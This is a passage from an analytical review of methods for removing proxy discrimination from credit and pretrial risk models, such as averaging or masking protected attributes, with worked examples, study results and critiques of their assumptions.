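According to *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024), Pope and Sydnor proposed the averaged version in 2011, building on work by Ross and Yinger (2002). They illustrated it with data from an American program that uses statistical predictions to refer unemployed people to job-search assistance. They argued that the adjustment removes proxy effects, as banning every contentious variable would, but keeps the variables' legitimate predictive power.

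In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) applied the idea to pretrial release decisions and proposed two algorithms. The "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm trains on everyone with race included, then predicts using the population's average value of race for each person. In a linear model, this is the same as averaging each person's predictions over the population's distribution of race. The "minorities-as-whites" algorithm trains only on white people and applies the resulting weights to everyone.

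They tested both on 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York City courts released between 2008 and 2013. The models predicted who would miss a court appearance from age, current charges, criminal record, past missed appearances and average county income. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss an appearance than white defendants who matched them on these inputs. As the omitted-variable formula implies, leaving out race distorted other weights. A drunk-driving charge, which was three times as common among white defendants, lowered predicted risk by 7.2 percentage points in the model without race but by 6.4 points in the model with it.

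Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Missed appearances among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Blind | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding-inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Most of the change came from not using race to make predictions. Correcting the other weights added less than a percentage point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, citywide over five years, the colorblinding-inputs algorithm would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than the blind model, with 76 more missed appearances. The comparison is useful because their blind model left out only race.

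Adjusted models should be slightly less accurate than blind ones. Given enough data, a well-fitted blind model predicts as accurately as its inputs allow, partly by using their links with race. An adjusted model with the same inputs loses the predictive power that comes from those links, so it can't be more accurate overall.

#### Train then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) formally defined the problem in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*. A model shows explicit discrimination if it treats two people differently when they differ only in the protected attribute. To detect latent discrimination, they compare the model with the most accurate model that uses all the data, including the attribute. If this full model ranks one person as riskier than another in the same group, a fair model may rank them equally but must not reverse their order. By this test, the blind model that ranks the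 punctual shopper as riskier than the late payer shows latent discrimination.

Their remedy, "train then mask", trains the model with the protected attribute, sets that attribute to the same value for everyone when predicting, and then adds a constant to all scores to make the decisions as accurate as possible. They proved that this gives the most accurate model that meets both conditions, provided that the full model is "separable". Roughly, a separable model combines everything else about a person into a single score before taking the protected attribute into account.

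One of their tests used a German data set of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute. The table shows the results for their linear models.

| Model | Younger people approved | Older people approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with age | 60% | 86% | 75% |
| Blind | 64% | 87% | 73% |
| Train then mask | 61% | 80% | 74% |

Masking narrowed the approval gap between older and younger people from 23 points in the blind model to 19, but only because approvals fell more among older people than among younger ones. With a neural network, approvals fell from 67% to 60% for younger people and from 84% to 76% for older people. The number of people who get loans depends on the constant that the method adds as well as on the corrected weights. A lender could choose a constant that leads to more approvals, but would lose some accuracy. The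 data cover so few people that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Ghili and colleagues argue that forcing equal approval rates can hurt a group that faces discrimination but still does better than others. They imagine a college that admits three quarters of one group and half of another. The first group has better test scores, but the college rejects an applicant from that group while admitting an otherwise identical applicant from the second. Equalizing admission rates would hurt the first group further, whereas their method would increase its advantage.

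#### A version for credit cards

Breeden and Leonova (2021), in *Creating Unbiased Machine Learning Models by Design*, adapted the idea to lending with two models. The first predicts default from protected attributes alone. The second uses ordinary credit data to explain the remaining variation in default. When the lender assesses an applicant, it replaces the first model's output with an average. They tested this on 146,500 credit card accounts, mostly held by people with low credit scores, and found no significant loss of accuracy. They did not know each borrower's race, sex or age, so they used census averages for the borrowers' zip codes.

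Fitting the protected attributes first also changes the estimates. In case Z, the first model would attribute the whole 9.2-point difference between the groups to group membership, although 1.2 points of it arise because the signal is more common in group 1. A second model fitted to what remains would then give the signal 2.5 points instead of 3. Training on all the inputs together avoids this error.

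### When the chosen value changes the ranking

In an additive model, changing A shifts everyone's predicted risk by the same amount, so the ranking of applicants is the same whichever value the lender chooses. In case Z, fixing A at group 0 puts everyone 4 points below the averaged prediction, and fixing it at group 1 puts everyone 4 points above. A logistic regression without interactions also keeps its ranking, but the shift is equal in log-odds, not in percentage points.

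The choice can change the ranking if a variable's effect differs between groups (an interaction). Suppose the signal adds 6 percentage points to the risk in group 0 and nothing in group 1, while a late payment adds 4 points in both. The starting risks are still 5% and 13%.

| Value of A | Has the signal, pays on time | No signal, pays late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at group 0 | 11% | 9% |
| Averaged | 12% | 13% |
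| Fixed at group 1 | 13% | 17% |

A lender that treats everyone as a member of group 0 would prefer the late payer, while one that averages across groups would prefer the punctual shopper. Neither uses the applicant's own group, but they can disagree about who gets the loan.

The New York data contain such differences. A property charge lowered predicted risk by 1.3 points in Yang and Dobbie's model trained on everyone but raised it by 2.6 points in the model trained only on white defendants. If the courts had released 70% of defendants, they would have released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants using the white-only model than using the blind model. Yang and Dobbie defend using white people as the reference group by arguing that biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' criminal records. A lender would need a comparable reason to think that one group's data measured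 creditworthiness better.

Averaging has a different weakness when the protected group is small. Tenev, an economist at an American bank regulator, examined 2,067,993 mortgage applications from 2018, 7.2% of them from Hispanic or Latino applicants. Lenders denied these applicants more often overall, but among people whose debt payments exceeded 80% of income, they denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of others. An average weighted by group size would be 79.6%, almost the same as the majority's rate. A lender using an adjusted model might therefore deny a Hispanic applicant whom it would accept using the full model.

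Tenev proposes using each applicant's most favorable prediction across the groups instead. In the table above, that means 11% for the punctual shopper and 9% for the late payer. These predictions would underestimate defaults, so the lender would have to rescale them.

The corrections have another limit because Tenev's models predict loan officers' decisions, not defaults. Suppose officers avoided a neighborhood because of its residents' ethnicity but treated everyone who lived there alike. In a model that included the neighborhood, an applicant's own ethnicity would add no predictive information, so neither fixing nor averaging it would remove the penalty. When Tenev added artificial bias to the mortgage decisions, the corrections recovered some of the original decisions, but the results depended on whether the bias worked through a proxy.

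#### Models that ignore the attribute

The adjustment also works only if the model gives the protected attribute the right weight in training, which machine-learning methods may not do. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested this on American mortgage records and German credit data with a lasso, a regression method that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The lasso kept race in some training samples and dropped it in others, and when it kept race, the weight varied. If the lasso drops race, the adjusted model is the same as one trained without race. After Gillis gave everyone the same value of race or sex, models trained on different samples still produced meaningfully different disparities.

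In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Yang and Dobbie suggested removing each input's average association with race before training, so that the algorithm could not choose whether to use race. This would miss combinations of inputs. In the earlier example of two shops, half of each group uses each shop, so there is no average difference to remove, but knowing whether a person uses each of the two shops reveals their group. If the lender also had to adjust new applicants' data in this way, it would need to know their race, and two people with the same data could get different predictions. With a lasso, a simpler solution is to exempt race from the rule that drops inputs. Tree-based methods such as XGBoost have no equally simple solution.

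### Lam's five steps

Lam turned the adjustment into a procedure for alternative credit data:

1. Keep only variables with a causal link to creditworthiness, which rules out class P, such as names.
2. Check that each value of a variable occurs in every group, and remove or replace any value that does not.
3. Train the model with A among its inputs.
4. Predict with A set to a default value, such as white for race and male for sex, and compare the result with the prediction for the applicant's actual attributes.
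5. Compare the lending decisions with those from a traditional credit score, to check that the new model is less discriminatory for every protected group.

Lam mainly adds the causal graph, which gives a reason for including some variables and excluding others. In theory, the first step isn't needed to remove spurious effects, because a correctly adjusted model gives no weight to a variable like the signal in case P. But the step is a sensible precaution with real data, where the model may estimate the group's effect inaccurately.

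The fourth step has changed since the 2024 paper. Lam's 2025 slides recommend a weighted average of the predictions for different values of A. This avoids making white men the standard for everyone, and it usually keeps overall predicted risk closer to actual risk.

The fifth step matters more than Lam suggests, because the adjustment does not ensure that disparate impact is corrected. Lam argues that the procedure also corrects it, since alternative data can reveal good borrowers whom the credit file misses. That may happen, but the signal can also create a gap between groups. In case Z, a lender without the signal would assign everyone a risk of 10.2%, and adding the signal with exactly the right weight creates a gap of 1.2 points. An adjusted model can therefore produce a smaller gap than a blind model with the same data but a larger one than the traditional score.

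Lam also acknowledges that A may not be the only confounder. Family wealth, for example, could influence both where people live and whether they repay, even among people of the same race. The adjustment removes the part of a postcode's weight that comes from race, but the remaining weight may not be the postcode's causal effect. Separately, American law may not allow lenders to train models with race at all.

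### Overlap and the historically Black college

The adjusted model in effect estimates how likely a white person with the applicant's data would be to default. The lender can estimate this only if some white borrowers had the same data. For a postcode with mostly Black residents, the lender needs enough white residents to see how local conditions affect them. Lam gives attendance at a historically Black college as an example that fails this requirement, because very few white people attend these colleges.

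Suppose that no white borrower attended the college. As in the earlier example, the default rate is 5% for white borrowers and 10% for Black borrowers, and attending the college lowers anyone's rate by 2 points. Its graduates, all of them Black, therefore default at a rate of 8%. A decision tree might put these graduates in a branch of their own. Changing their race to white would then not change their predicted rate, because the branch contains no white borrowers to compare them with. With race set to white for all borrowers, the model would predict 8% for the graduates and 5% for everyone else, so the college would seem to raise the default rate by 3 points even though it lowers it by 2.

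Lam says that a model can't separate the college's effect from the effect of race in such a case, but an additive regression can do so by comparing Black graduates of the college with other Black borrowers. The regression would estimate the 2-point benefit and predict a 3% risk for a graduate with race set to white. This prediction assumes that the college would help white students equally, which no data can test.

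Lam proposes removing only the value, not the whole education variable. Graduates of the college would then get the same prediction as people whose college the lender doesn't know, perhaps 5%. That is better than 8%, but it ignores that their education makes them safer borrowers. Because nearly all of these graduates are Black, the precaution harms the group it is meant to protect.

Having a few people from each group is not enough either. At the attendance rates in the earlier example, 100,000 borrowers would include 240 Black graduates of the college and 44 other graduates. At a default rate of 3%, only one or two of the 44 would default, which is far too few to estimate the college's effect for that group.

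Checking each variable separately can also miss failures of overlap. Each of the two shops has customers from both groups, so both would pass, but every combination of the two occurs in only one group, so it fails. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to check them all.

### The mortgage survey experiment

Lam tested the procedure on the National Survey of Mortgage Originations, in which two federal agencies ask borrowers about their experience getting a mortgage. The survey's public data include borrowers' race and later repayment. Lam focused on white and Black borrowers and counted a loan as defaulted if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind.

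Lam trained three models with LightGBM, which, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees. The first used all 1,012 features and race. The blind model left out race and every feature whose correlation with being Black was above 0.05 or below −0.05, 89 features in total. Lam treated these as stand-ins for alternative data that might act as a proxy for race. The adjusted model was trained on all the features and race, but treated everyone as white when making predictions. The overlap check found no problems. Lam trained each model on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process 30 times with different random starting points.

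The slides give the AUC for each model:

| Borrowers | With race | Blind | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8761 | 0.8705 | 0.8758 |
| White | 0.8728 | 0.8675 | 0.8728 |
| Black | 0.8190 | 0.8111 | 0.8186 |

Overall, the adjusted model recovered about 94% of the accuracy that the blind model had lost, and for Black borrowers it recovered about 95%. Lam presents this as evidence that lenders can use alternative data without redlining.

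The blind and adjusted models differ in two ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the adjustment caused the gain. The adjusted model used race in training, but it also regained the 89 features. A fair comparison needs a fourth model that keeps all 1,012 features and leaves out only race, like the blind models of Yang and Dobbie and of Ghili and colleagues. With enough data, such a model would be at least as accurate overall as the adjusted one, so the restored features probably explain the whole overall gain. Among Black borrowers, the adjustment could improve the ranking by correcting the weights, but the experiment can't separate that improvement from the effect of the restored features.

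The result for white borrowers is less informative than it looks. These borrowers were already recorded as white, so treating everyone as white left their predictions unchanged and the two AUCs had to match.

Setting race to white reduced the AUC for Black borrowers by only 0.0004. Perhaps race predicted little once the model had so many other inputs. Or the trees might have used the 89 correlated features in place of race, as the lasso sometimes did in Gillis's test, in which case changing the race variable would leave much of the spurious effect in place. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, so one would have to examine how the predictions depend on the correlated features to tell which is right.

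AUC is a poor measure of the correction. In case Z, the blind and averaged models have the same AUC because both rank everyone with the signal above everyone without it. Lam reports no approval rates, interest rates or average predictions by race, so the experiment doesn't show whether Black borrowers would have been better off.

The data also limit the conclusions. Everyone in the survey already had a mortgage, so it excludes people whom lenders refused, including many of those alternative data is supposed to help. Lam selected the 89 features by their correlation with race, so they are not alternative data in the usual sense. The threshold of 0.05 is low enough to include ordinary financial information that a real lender would keep, and dropping it would make the blind model look worse than the ones lenders actually use. Lam has published the code, and the survey data are public, so other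 researchers could add the missing model and report approval rates.

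## Whether the assumptions behind the adjustment hold

A better version of Lam's experiment could show how much accuracy the adjustment costs, but not whether lenders should use it. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. Race and sex can be causes of other facts about an applicant, such as a postcode.
2. Correcting for race and sex is enough to prevent discrimination, even if other confounders remain.
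3. Race should not influence a loan decision through the spurious path, but it may do so through creditworthiness.
4. The repayment records of past borrowers show how risky new applicants are.
5. A lender may use predictions that are too low for one group and too high for another.

### Whether race and sex are causes

An arrow from race to postcode implies that the two are separate things, and that either could change while the other kept its meaning. Philosophers call this property modularity. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that race and sex lack it, and compares them with religion. Suppose a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. If the graph were modular, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is,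 not a separate effect of it.

In their view, many supposed effects of race and sex help make up those categories. If race were only a physical trait, like attached earlobes, refusing someone because of it might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be the distinctive wrong people call discrimination. The objection applies directly to Lam's procedure, which treats a Black resident of a mostly Black postcode as a white person living there. If segregation is part of what race is in America, changing a person's race while keeping their postcode doesn't measure the effect of race.

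Some writers keep the causal language but replace race with something easier to change. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), VanderWeele and Robinson would ask about the effects of factors such as education and socioeconomic status. Others study the effect of how people perceive someone's race. That works for a loan officer, but a credit model doesn't perceive people, and the history that tied race to postcodes involved much more than perception.

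*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) keeps race as a cause by describing it at two levels. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Both explanations can be true because red is a more general description of crimson. Race can likewise be a general description of more specific facts about a person, and it causes an outcome if changing those facts would change the outcome. The analyst has to state which facts make up race. If postcode is one of them, a lender arguably shouldn't use it. If it isn't, the analyst can keep Lam's arrow.

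*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) shows that the choice of comparison matters too. A study can compare responses to a Black and a white person who are otherwise identical, or to a Black and a white person who each have traits typical of their group. Both comparisons measure a well-defined effect. In an experiment Leavitt reanalyzed, Hispanic voters favored Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when everything else was equal. On Leavitt's account, membership in a racial group depends on real or presumed descent, so the white resident of a mostly Black postcode is unusual but not a contradiction.

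A lender can avoid most of this dispute, because the averaged model needs only the default rates of people in each group who have the same data. Nobody has to imagine changing anyone's race. The test for latent discrimination proposed by Ghili and colleagues also needs no causal graph. On this reading, the signal's 3 points in case Z are the difference in default rates between people in the same group with and without the signal.

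That is a good defense of the calculation, but it doesn't answer the moral part of the objection. If living in a segregated neighborhood is part of being Black in America, a lender that gives a postcode only its within-group weight may still be penalizing people for being Black.

### Confounders other than race

Lam maintains that controlling for protected attributes is enough to prevent proxy discrimination and disparate treatment, although other confounders may remain. We can test this with a variation on the two-group example. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 come from poor families. In both groups, 15% of people from poor families default, compared with 5% of everyone else. The shopping signal is present in 80% of people from poor families and 20% of everyone else, and has no effect on default.

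A blind model would add 5.8 points of risk for the signal. The averaged model would still add 5.1 points, because even within each group, people with the signal are more likely to come from poor families. With a cut-off of 10%, a lender using either model would refuse everyone with the signal, or 56% of group 1 and 32% of group 0.

Lam's claim is therefore right only in a narrow sense. The averaged model gives the same prediction to people with the same data, whatever their race, and it no longer uses the signal to guess their race. But a racial difference in family wealth still affects the decision through a shopping habit that has no effect on anyone's risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether family wealth counts as part of an applicant's creditworthiness. If it does, the signal roughly measures something relevant, but otherwise the lender is penalizing people for having poor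 parents, and more of those people are in group 1.

Correcting for only one confounder can make a weight less accurate. Suppose race made the signal look 3 points too risky and region made it look 3 points too safe. The two errors would cancel, so the blind model would have the right weight by luck. Correcting for race alone would leave the signal looking 3 points too safe.

The protected attribute and the alternative data may also share a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, use religion as an example. Parents' religion influences their children's religion, so it is a good proxy for the children's religion without being an effect of it. Suppose parents' religion also affects which school their children attend and how much money they inherit. Controlling for an applicant's own religion would then leave some of the link between school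 and repayment in place. *Causal Fairness Analysis* warns that assuming away such historical links can seriously limit any study of fairness.

#### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Lenders can't correct for a confounder they haven't measured, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much it would matter. The method goes back at least to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. By the omitted-variable formula, the error remaining within a group is the hidden confounder's effect on the default rate times the difference in how common it is among people with and without the signal. In case Z, a hidden factor that raised the default rate by 10 percentage points could account for the signal's entire 3-point effect if it were 30 percentage points more common among people with the signal. Someone who knows the borrowers can then judge whether such a factor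 is likely to exist.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed a sensitivity analysis for whole causal graphs. In one example, they predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, using only the parts of those inputs that race does not explain. If the assumed graph is right, changing a student's race would not change the prediction. They then supposed that a hidden common cause linked the unexplained parts, set a maximum for the correlation between them, and calculated the worst unfairness that could result.

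The fair models became less fair as the hidden confounding grew, but even when it was strong, they deteriorated less than blind models or models that used race. This is encouraging for causal methods in general, but it is not enough to justify the adjusted model, which keeps the full credit file, including the parts that race explains.

### The line between the spurious and indirect paths

In Lam's graph, race affects default only through creditworthiness. The spurious path from a postcode to default (Z ← A → W → Y) therefore reflects real differences in people's ability to repay, just as the indirect path through the credit file does. It is not obvious why a lender should act on those differences in one case and ignore them in the other.

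The best answer is that the blind model in case Z overstates the risk of people in group 0 who shop at the chain because most of the chain's other customers belong to group 1. The overstatement would disappear if the lender compared these people only with members of their own group. A late payment, by contrast, raises predicted risk even when the lender compares people within one group.

This answer works whatever causes the residual gap, and the cause is usually unknown. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that borrowers with the same income and credit history may differ in whether friends and relatives can help them through a bad month, which would be a form of unmeasured creditworthiness. The gap could also come from past discrimination. Often both causes will apply, as when unfairly low pay leaves workers with less savings.

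The same history also affects the indirect path, and the adjusted model does not remove its influence there. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs are legitimate. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank asking a regulator to approve certain "allowed" variables, such as salary, that are correlated with a protected attribute. The bank would have to show a business need for each one. They doubt that this will be easy, and give the example of a state government that prefers job applicants from prestigious universities because past hires from those universities did best. That preference disadvantages Black applicants. A lender that uses education has the same problem, which no statistical adjustment will solve.

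#### What it takes to separate the paths

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tried to separate the direct and indirect paths using 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The outcome is the lender's decision (D), not default, and the traditional data (X) consist of debt relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value, income and credit score. Writing C for the income level and minority share of the applicant's census tract, the direct effect is the average of

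Pr(denied | Black, X, C) − Pr(denied | white, X, C)

with X distributed as it is among white applicants from similar tracts. The indirect effect is the change in Black applicants' denial rate when their X changes from the white distribution to their own.

| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 |
| Direct | 1.9 |
| Indirect | 6.1 |
| – through debt relative to income | 2.4 |
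| – through credit score | 1.6 |
| – through income | 1.4 |
| – through loan size relative to home value | 0.7 |

Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the gap comes from financial differences and that the other 23% is a lower bound on direct discrimination. The confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so even the sampling error is large. The assumptions are a bigger problem:

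- **No hidden common cause of X and the decision.** Savings could affect both the size of the loan someone needs and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam says the method allows for such factors, but the proof treats the denial rate among people who have a given X as the rate that would result from giving people that X. That is valid only if no such factor exists.
- **Accurate measures of X.** The public data contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate for approved applicants and from the stated reason for denial for the rest. The scores therefore already contain information about the decision they are supposed to explain.
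- **A correct causal order.** The analysis treats the census tract as something that precedes race. In Lam's graph, race affects where people live. Rajamanickam acknowledges that reclassifying the tract would make the direct effect smaller and the indirect effect larger.

The paper's sensitivity analysis uses the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both race and denial to explain away the direct effect. The E-value is a risk ratio of 1.68, below the 2 that Rajamanickam gives as a sign of robustness, and for the lower end of the confidence interval it is only about 1.1. Applicants' actual credit scores could well be that strongly associated with both. The split between 77% and 23% is therefore best read as a description of the data under one set of assumptions, and the 23% may reflect unmeasured creditworthiness as well as discrimination.

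Isolating the spurious path would be even harder. It would require data on repayment as well as lending decisions, and a way to tell whether the alternative data affects creditworthiness or is only correlated with it.

### What repayment records leave out

Repayment records cover only people who received a loan, and many approved applicants turn down their offers. In the applications from 2021 to 2023 that Coots and colleagues examined, only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted. Lower-risk borrowers often leave for a better offer, so the people whose repayment the lender sees may be riskier than approved applicants as a whole.

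These filters can distort the weight of a variable even in a model trained with race. Suppose half of each kind of borrower in case Z have savings. Those with savings default 4 points less often than the average for their group and shopping habits, and those without default 4 points more often. Past loan officers approved customers of the chain only if they had savings, but approved everyone else. The records would then show these default rates:

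| Group | With signal | Without signal | Apparent effect of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 12% | 13% | −1 point |
| Group 0 | 4% | 5% | −1 point |

The signal actually adds 3 points of risk, but it now seems to lower risk by 1 point. Controlling for race doesn't correct this error, because the error is the same in both groups. Adding savings to the model would correct it, but only if the officers recorded what they knew.

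In the thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) proposes that institutions stop treating past outcomes as a complete record and learn directly which decisions work best. This involves randomly approving a few applicants whom the current model would refuse. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn how such applicants repay, which its data would otherwise not show.

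The terms of a loan can also affect whether the borrower defaults. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs $372 a month at 20% interest and $398 at 25%. If past lenders charged group 1 higher rates for the same risk, the larger payments would have caused some more defaults, and group 1 would look riskier in the records than it was.

The adjustment helps if lenders based the higher price on race itself, because a model trained with race as an input attributes the extra defaults to race and does not count them against individual applicants. But if lenders charged more in certain postcodes, the extra defaults become part of the model's weight on postcode, and the adjustment does not remove them.

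### Calibration within groups

Even with perfect records, an adjusted model predicts the wrong default rate for each group. In case Z, the predictions compare with actual default rates as follows:

| Borrowers | Actual | Blind model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, signal | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| Group 1, no signal | 13% | 7.7% | 9% |
| **Group 1 overall** | 14.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Group 0, signal | 8% | 14% | 12% |
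| Group 0, no signal | 5% | 7.7% | 9% |
| **Group 0 overall** | 5.6% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

The blind model understates group 1's risk by 3.3 points and overstates group 0's by the same amount. The averaged model increases both errors to 4 points. Ghili and colleagues concede that every method for preventing proxy effects, including their own, fails to keep predictions calibrated.

In defense of the averaged model, most of this loss comes from not using an applicant's race, and lenders already accept that omission when they use blind models. The averaged model also makes the same error for everyone in a group, so it correctly estimates the difference in risk between any two members. The blind model, by contrast, overstates risk by 2.7 points for some people in group 0 and by 6 for others, depending on where they shop.

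However, the averaged model understates the risk for all borrowers with the signal taken together, predicting a default rate of 12% when the actual rate is 14%, and overstates it for the rest, predicting 9% when the rate is 7.7%. A competitor with a blind model could offer lower prices to people without the signal, leaving the lender that uses the averaged model with more of the customers whose risk it understates. Understating risk doesn't always benefit the borrower either, since someone who gets a loan and defaults ends up with a worse credit record.

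#### Evidence from a fintech lender

Coots and colleagues examined calibration in 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American fintech platform made in 2019. They had every variable in the platform's risk model, which used traditional and nontraditional data. The platform did not know borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses and sex from first names.

The analysis began with profits because default rates alone can't show whether a lender favors one group. Even if a lender rejects everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, two groups of borrowers can default at different rates, because more members of one group may be just below the cut-off. But if the lender prices loans accurately, it should earn similar profits from each group, or slightly more from riskier groups if it wants compensation for the risk.

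| Borrowers | Annual return on loans | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% |

Black borrowers and men were therefore paying less than their risk would justify, and women more. The platform had aimed for higher returns from Black and male borrowers than from white and female ones, so a deliberate choice to accept lower returns from these groups does not explain the result. Coots and colleagues also found similar gaps when they estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, so differences in how people shop for loans are unlikely to be the main cause.

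The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model blind to race and gender on the same variables. The model underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. The platform's prices showed the same pattern, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

This is good evidence that a residual gap can persist in a model with a large set of traditional and alternative data. If it does, the omitted-variable formula implies that the model will attribute some spurious risk to any input that is more common among Black borrowers than among otherwise similar people. The amount may be modest, since the raw difference in default between Black and white borrowers was 2.7 points and the part that the model's inputs leave unexplained is presumably smaller. Errors in the estimates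 of race could hide some of that unexplained part, however.

Adding race and sex to the model corrected the calibration for every group. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667, but approvals would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Coots and colleagues present these figures only as an illustration, since the law does not allow a lender to use such a model.

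#### Why the two remedies conflict

The calibrated and adjusted models both include race in training, but only the calibrated model uses each applicant's own race to make predictions. In case Z, calibration would widen the blind model's gap between the two groups' average predictions, while the adjustment would narrow it by removing the spurious effect. A lender that switched from a blind model to an adjusted one would therefore undercharge group 1 by even more and look worse on the profit test.

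The conflict also changes who benefits from the adjustment. Women in the study defaulted less than the blind model predicted. Spurious weights on traits common among women partly offset this kind of overprediction, and an adjusted model removes the offset. In the reversed version of case Z, where group 1 is the safer group, its actual default rate is 6.8%, but the blind model predicts 10.1% and the averaged model 10.8%. So the method that lowers predicted risk for Black borrowers would tend to raise it for women.

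The choice is between charging people according to their group's actual risk and refusing to count group membership at all. The choice would be unnecessary if the other inputs explained the whole residual gap, because the blind, adjusted and calibrated models would then make the same predictions. Coots and colleagues consider looking for such inputs, but say it is unclear what they are or whether lenders could collect them.

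## Removing, altering or constraining the data instead

Training an adjusted model requires records of each past borrower's protected attribute, which American lenders mostly avoid using to build models. They usually drop suspicious variables instead. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*. Most reported relying mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input at a time and retraining the model to see whether the gap between groups shrinks.

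### Dropping variables

Dropping the shopping signal is the right remedy in case P, because the signal has no effect on default. In case Z, dropping it removes the 3 real points along with the 3.3 spurious ones. Every borrower then gets a predicted risk of 10.2%, and the AUC falls to 0.5, whereas the averaged model would have kept it at 0.583.

Removing a variable can also shift its spurious effect to another variable. Suppose that in case P the lender also knows who owns a certain phone. As with the shopping signal, 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 own the phone, and owning it has no effect on default. Within each group, phone ownership is unrelated to shopping. A linear model that uses both signals adds 3.6 points of spurious risk for each. If the lender drops the shopping signal, the phone's weight rises to 4.2 points because it now reflects more of the group difference. The predicted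 risk for someone who owns the phone but shops elsewhere would rise from 10.7% to 12.5%.

A lender could go further and drop everything correlated with race, but if creditworthiness differs between groups, any accurate measure of it will be correlated with race too. The low-balance warning, which race affects only through financial trouble, has a correlation of 0.15 with group membership, three times the limit Lam used for the blind model in the mortgage experiment. Lam's blind model lost little accuracy without its correlated features, but it still had 923 others, far more than a lender has for someone with a thin file.

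FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* describes a test in which FinRegLab and two Stanford professors asked technology companies to propose less discriminatory versions of credit models, then ran test data through the proposals. Dropping the features that seemed to drive disparities did not make the models less discriminatory and often made their predictions much worse. The phone example suggests one reason, that the remaining inputs substitute for the missing one.

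### Subtracting group averages

Instead of dropping the signal, a lender can subtract from it the average for the applicant's group. In case Z the averages are 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0, and a regression on the altered signal gives

predicted risk = 10.2 + 3 × (Z − group average)

| Borrowers | Altered signal | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, signal | 0.4 | 11.4% |
| Group 1, no signal | −0.6 | 8.4% |
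| Group 0, signal | 0.8 | 12.6% |
| Group 0, no signal | −0.2 | 9.6% |

The altered signal averages zero in both groups, so its covariance with A is zero. The spurious part of the weight in the omitted-variable formula is therefore also zero, which leaves the correct weight of 3 points.

However, two customers of the same chain now get different scores because they belong to different groups, and the lender needs to know A for every applicant. The alteration also removes the 1.2-point difference between the groups that comes from the signal's own effect, so the average prediction is 10.2% in both. Approval rates can still differ. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender approves 40% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. With a cut-off of 9%, it approves the same 40% of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

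The lender could use the group averages only to find the weight, and subtract the overall average of 0.4 from everyone's signal when scoring. The predictions would then be 12% with the signal and 9% without it, the same as the averaged model's.

#### Upstart's treatment of colleges

Upstart has used a version of this method that doesn't require each applicant's race. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company compares the average income of each college's graduates with the average for its category, either "minority-serving" or other, and then groups colleges by the result. Upstart counts a college as minority-serving if at least 80% of its students belong to the same racial group.

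Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so the model treats it the same as a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

This prevents the model from marking down minority-serving colleges as a class for their graduates' lower incomes. But the correction applies to the college, not the applicant, so it does nothing directly for Black graduates of other colleges, including those just below the 80% cutoff. If some of the income difference came from the colleges' own teaching or costs, the method would remove that part too.

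#### Matching whole distributions

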